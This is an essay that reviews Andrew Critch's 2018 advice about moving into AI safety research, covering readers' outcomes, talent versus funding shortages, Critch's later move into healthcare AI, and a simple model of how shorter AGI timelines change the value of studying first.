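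The usual objection to such work is that it brings AGI closer before anyone knows how to control it. One of the experts who wrote for 80,000 Hours thought this effect outweighed the benefits, except perhaps when a heavily safety-focused team kept its results private. Critch wrote that he was not worried that junior researchers would slightly speed up AI, or that they would fail to change their company's culture and become discouraged.

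He was afraid that they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies would then fill up with people who were "concerned about safety" while very little safety research got done, and everyone would feel safer than they were. He had seen this among researchers who cared about climate change. Some studied the roots of an arbitrary tree species and, when he asked how this would help, said it seemed relevant somehow. He contrasted them with scientists who had estimated their chance of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the air. He had no objection to society funding the tree root research, as long as nobody counted it as climate work.

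His argument was also partly about speed. He thought that people who believe their presence makes a technology safer will start new competitors elsewhere so they can be present there too, and that this makes the race worse.

The warning was for people who give career advice. Critch told people already thinking about AI research that he didn't want to discourage them, even from capabilities work. He advised them to get into a good graduate school and learn whatever helped them understand safety, without claiming that their early results helped anyone else. Once they could contribute, he said, they should turn to safety research that others could use.

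Graduate school also removes much of the need for savings to live on. Commenters pointed out that almost all good universities in the United States and continental Europe pay their PhD students, and one put the pay for a first-year student in Switzerland at $40,000. But five years of study would take up half of the ten years Critch thought might be left. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, whose author did technical AI safety work in a German PhD programme, objects that most papers have no effect on the world. This objection has less force against Critch's plan, because he expected early papers to be useful mainly to the people who wrote them.

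One commenter had known students who were very good at absorbing material but got lost when they had to find a new problem. Critch had partly allowed for this by saying that people can learn by producing things of little value to others. Another commenter expected about 4% of the people in any field to make 64% of the important advances, and thought it was best to let the field grow even if most of its members fooled themselves about their impact. Growing the field this way doesn't address Critch's worry, because the other 96% would still make it look as though someone was dealing with the problem.

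A third commenter questioned the line between capabilities and safety. Getting AI to learn from fewer examples is ordinary capabilities research, but it might also help a system learn what people value. Critch later went further in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), arguing that no field of technical research, including AI safety, is certain to be helpful however people apply it.

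Under Critch's 2018 advice, Nora could take a job improving speech recognition at a large laboratory in order to learn. She would have to be honest that this was her reason, and if a friend asked how many people at the laboratory worked on safety, she should not count herself.

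## What readers did, and how later advice compares

In the comments under *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, one reader said they planned to spend at least 40 hours over the summer thinking hard about AI timelines, to build a model detailed enough to base life decisions on. They promised to say publicly by 15 August whether they had done it.

In *Ikaxas' Shortform Feed*, Ikaxas reported only one conversation, which had suggested to Ikaxas that timelines might matter less than expected in deciding whether to drop everything and retrain for AI safety. Ikaxas made no further commitment.

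Lack of savings can't explain this, since 40 hours is one working week and the shortest leave Arnold described was six months. It fits the critic's complaint that the real obstacle was psychological. But Ikaxas's reason is also decent, because someone who would retrain on every plausible timeline, or on none of them, learns nothing useful by estimating the date more carefully.

Ikaxas stayed interested in the subject. In entries from 2026, on the same page, Ikaxas gives a chance of about 30% that current language models will scale up to a fully automated AI researcher. Otherwise, Ikaxas expects the field to need a new approach that takes 5 to 20 years to arrive. These are the explicit timelines Arnold had asked for, though Ikaxas does not credit them to his post and reached them without quitting a job to study. Ikaxas was also planning a reading group of about twelve weeks to prepare philosophers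 in their department to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

### The student who moved

A happier case is *Swimming Upstream*, which a PhD student published on LessWrong under the name TurnTrout on 3 June 2018. In January, TurnTrout had just finished reading Yudkowsky's Sequences and believed that people had to study for years before they were worthy of working on AI safety. CHAI, where Critch worked, was advertising a summer internship that required strong mathematics and a research proposal. TurnTrout had not yet read any results in the field and applied mainly to find out what to study.

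TurnTrout opened a 29-page survey of safety problems, picked the most interesting one and had an idea after about twenty minutes. The idea seemed likely to be either unoriginal or wrong, so TurnTrout looked for flaws in it and then ran experiments, which supported it. CHAI accepted TurnTrout's application.

TurnTrout was still doing a PhD on another subject. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on making decisions, had asked, "Why are you working on molecules, then?" To change subject, TurnTrout would have to give up a paid research position, had no promise of funding after the summer, and might end up tens of thousands of dollars in debt. TurnTrout asked CFAR staff, university advisers and safety researchers for advice, and imagined that a year had passed and the move had failed, to work out what might have caused the failure. By June,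 TurnTrout had a new supervisor and was about to start at CHAI.

*Swimming Upstream* links to Arnold's post, but TurnTrout credited the Sequences, a CFAR workshop and Salamon's question. Critch also co-founded CFAR, so he may have influenced TurnTrout's career more through the organisations he helped build than through the advice Arnold wrote down.

TurnTrout followed some of that advice, such as getting comments from people who think differently, but ignored the order of the steps. TurnTrout had no runway, did not spend a year studying privately, and started work about five months after finishing the Sequences. Graves's advice to get in touch too early rather than too late fits this case better. A mathematics student who replied to TurnTrout had taken a few years to realise that proving theorems might not be the right way to spend a life, and was also entering the field through a summer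 internship, at MIRI.

These stories are weak evidence of the post's effect. People who changed careers successfully have more reason to write about it than people who ran out of money, and we have no comparison group of similar people who never saw the post. Six posts and six comments link to it, which shows that people discussed it. None of the three readers described here is known to have saved three years of runway, quit and found a role in the field.

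### Arnold's second thoughts

When Arnold crossposted the essay in November 2018, he thought most of it was still relevant. In a February 2021 comment, he said it might be out of date and that he wasn't sure whether Critch still endorsed it. He had taken about seven months to turn the conversations into a post, and it still mainly addressed his own misunderstandings.

He used it as an example of a wider problem. In his experience, people give advice in private for about two years before anyone writes it up, and by then the situation has changed. A two-year delay takes up a fifth of a ten-year timeline but two-thirds of a three-year one. Readers who expect AGI within three years therefore have reason to put more weight on talking to people in the field, and less on career guides, than readers did in 2018.

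Arnold was also coming to think that writing was limited as a way to get people to act. Many people he knew in effective altruism had become ambitious after someone they respected took them to lunch and told them their work mattered, or that they were wasting their talents. Salamon's question to TurnTrout is an example. Arnold admitted he had tried to check whether such meetings were important and found no clear answer. One reader objected that Paul Graham's essays alone had given him permission to be ambitious. Arnold agreed that writing could have this effect, but thought hearing it in person added something.

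### Were people really scarcer than money?

Employers at the time broadly agreed with Critch that talent was scarcer than funding. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked effective altruist organisations to rate their shortages from 0 to 4, and they gave 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding. 80,000 Hours also asked how much money would make up for a typical recent junior hire being unable to work for anyone for three years. The reported figure was $1.3 million in 2017 and $1.05 million in 2018. For senior hires, it was $8.2 million and $7.4 million.

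Taken literally, these numbers are very strong evidence against earning to give. The New Yorker with $920 a month to spare could donate $33,120 in three years, which is about 3% of the 2018 figure for a junior hire. Leaving to seek a job would then be worth it even with a one in thirty chance of getting one.

I wouldn't take them literally, though.

80,000 Hours later accepted that the surveys had misled many readers. The surveys covered effective altruism as a whole and valued people who had already been hired, whereas most of the risk in Critch's advice falls on people who may never be hired. An organisation that would rather lose $350,000 a year than a junior employee could spend a lot on finding and training more junior staff. If it didn't, either its survey answer was imprecise or its managers had no time to supervise anyone else.

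Arnold's view in 2021 supports the second explanation. He guessed that management was the biggest bottleneck in effective altruism, with mentorship a close second, and that the best mentors were already busy. This was only his opinion, but it suggests that the shortage Critch described in 2018 had lasted at least three years.

### Paying people to start

Critch expected newcomers to fund themselves because donors could not easily tell who deserved the money. Some of Arnold's commenters thought the field should make more use of ordinary rewards to attract people. One was helping to run a contest for ideas about AI alignment that accepted entries of any size and sent feedback to every entrant. This commenter had started working on the subject to get attention on LessWrong, and recommended offering people grants, publication and popularity even if they didn't yet care much about the danger.

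Another commenter worried that money and prestige would attract people who did not understand the problem and would have a reason to redefine AI safety as something easier and more respectable, such as fixing self-driving cars. The organiser replied that people have always cooperated for pay, and that alignment research is easier to check than a builder's work on a house. A third commenter pointed out that AI research had become very prestigious without slowing down.

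That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a program that plays Go badly loses and hype about it soon fades, but research meant to control a future system can't be tested on that system yet. Critch's warning about researchers who pretend their work is relevant to safety supports this point. A grant that lasts a few months and ends with a concrete piece of work at least limits what a donor can lose on a bad choice.

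AI Safety Camp was trying something similar in 2018. Participants would work online in small teams for several months, with occasional help from experts, and then meet for two weeks in Gran Canaria to draft research papers. Newcomers would commit much less than if they lived on their savings for a year, and they would have colleagues. One of the organisers, Linda Linsefors, had a physics doctorate and had studied AI and AI safety online for about a year, but she still had a job elsewhere and hoped to work on safety full-time soon.

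Critch later worked on the donors' problem of choosing whom to fund. He designed a system for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes philanthropic money, to combine the judgements of several people who recommend grants. This spreads the work of choosing, but it doesn't make it easier to judge how promising a stranger is.

### What Critch did next

Critch worked full-time at CHAI until 2021. In 2020 he and David Krueger published a research agenda on how AI could threaten human survival, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He then co-founded Encultured AI, which now does business as HealthcareAgents, and by spring 2022 he was running it full-time and spending about one day a week at CHAI.

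Critch explained the change in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, which implies a 75% chance of arrival in 2026–2029 if it did not arrive in 2025. The end of 2029 is close to the date he had in mind in 2018, when he thought there might be only ten years left, but by 2024 the time remaining had halved.

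He also gave humanity a 15% chance of surviving. He thought most of the danger would come after AGI, as machines took over industries that could run without people while some humans willingly let it happen. Healthcare, farming, education and entertainment need human customers, so he wanted those industries to grow rich enough from AI to defend human interests. He encouraged young effective altruists to start businesses that grow by helping people, and wrote that the movement focused too much on government and technical work.

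This is quite different from telling people to live on their savings and study. A business can pay its founder and help its customers whether AGI arrives in three years or thirty, while a year of private study may produce nothing if no job follows. But most people can't start a successful healthcare company, and the argument that such companies would protect humanity is speculative. Industries that don't need humans could also lobby far harder if they became far larger. One reader wrote that they hadn't believed this reasoning at the time and still didn't. Critch also had a company to promote, though he said he would find helping patients rewarding even if the larger plan failed.

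Critch's own history also suggests that six months to two years is an optimistic estimate for working out what to do. He began working on the control of AI in 2012 and wrote that it took him most of the years until 2021 to realise he should build a business. He did useful work in the meantime, which is easier in a job than in private study.

### When a year is a third of the time

Suppose someone expects AGI in T years and could already do some useful work. If a year of study multiplies their yearly output by m, and only work done before AGI counts, studying is worthwhile when

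m(T − 1) > T, or m > T/(T − 1).

The table gives the improvement they would need just to break even.

| Years until AGI | After one year of study | After two years of study |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |
| 7 | 17% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with AI safety and existential risk gave a median date of 2033, about seven years away, for a 50% chance of AGI. On that timeline, a year of study still looks reasonable for many people. On a three-year timeline, two years of study would leave only one year for work, so the study would have to triple someone's output to make up for the lost time.

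The table doesn't apply to people who can't contribute without studying first, since a short useful career is better than none. It matters most for people with skills MIRI could already use, like the software developer who wrote to Arnold.

One LessWrong reader used a rule from mathematics to justify a longer period of exploring. Someone who sees a series of options one at a time, and can't go back, has the best chance of picking the single best one if they pass over the first 37% or so and then take the next one that beats them all. The reader expected AGI in about 15 years and concluded that five or six years of exploring were acceptable. With three years, the rule would allow 13 months. But under this rule, choosing the second-best option counts as a complete failure, and a second-best career in AI safety could still be very useful.

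As AI does more of the research, studying first could become either more or less worthwhile. If better tools would double a researcher's output each year, three years of work would be worth 1, 2 and 4. Spending the first year on study would lose one-seventh of the total, and a 17% improvement in later output would make up for it. If AI instead takes over the researcher's tasks and their contribution falls from 4 to 2 to 1, a first year of study would lose four-sevenths, and they would need to become more than twice as productive to make up for it. People who expect to direct AI systems therefore lose less by preparing than people learning tasks those systems will soon do.

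AI also shortens some of the preparation. In 2026 Ikaxas had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, grade four detailed forecasts of AI progress against events and build a dashboard of the results. Comparing them by hand could easily have taken much of the 40 hours from the old promise. But Ikaxas had not checked everything, and a person planning a career around the results would need to know enough to check them.

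### Saving and degrees on a shorter timeline

Saving first is hard to justify for someone who has no savings and expects AGI in three years. The New Yorker would need a little over 13 months to save six months of runway, and after six months of study would have just under 17 months left. Saving a full year of runway would take nearly 27 months, leaving only about three after the same six months of study. They would do better to apply for jobs and grants now and study in the evenings.

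Five-year degrees have a similar problem. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032, a year before the survey's median date and well after Critch expected AGI. But this timing counts against a PhD only if the student treats it as preparation. TurnTrout was in the second year of his PhD and used it to start working on safety almost at once.

Nobody knows which timeline is right, and acting on a short one has drawbacks if it's wrong. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, separates how likely each timeline is from how much good a person could do if it came true. Forethought doubts that two common arguments for giving short timelines extra weight are sufficient: that fewer people are preparing for them, and that the risk of AI taking over is higher.

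Suppose AGI is equally likely to take 3 years or 20. If a year of work is worth the same in both cases, a year of study must raise later output by about 10% to make up for the lost year of work. If work is worth five times as much in the short case, the increase must be 21%. Both figures are far below the 50% needed by someone who is sure of three years, so even a fairly worried person should not plan as though the short timeline were certain.

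*Enough about AI timelines*, an EA Forum discussion, advises readers to stop changing plans with every new model and choose work that makes sense on any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. One commenter agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, and recommended planning around the whole range of dates. For someone with a job and a few months of savings, this approach favours steps they can reverse, such as a short fellowship or a reading group, over resigning to study for two years.
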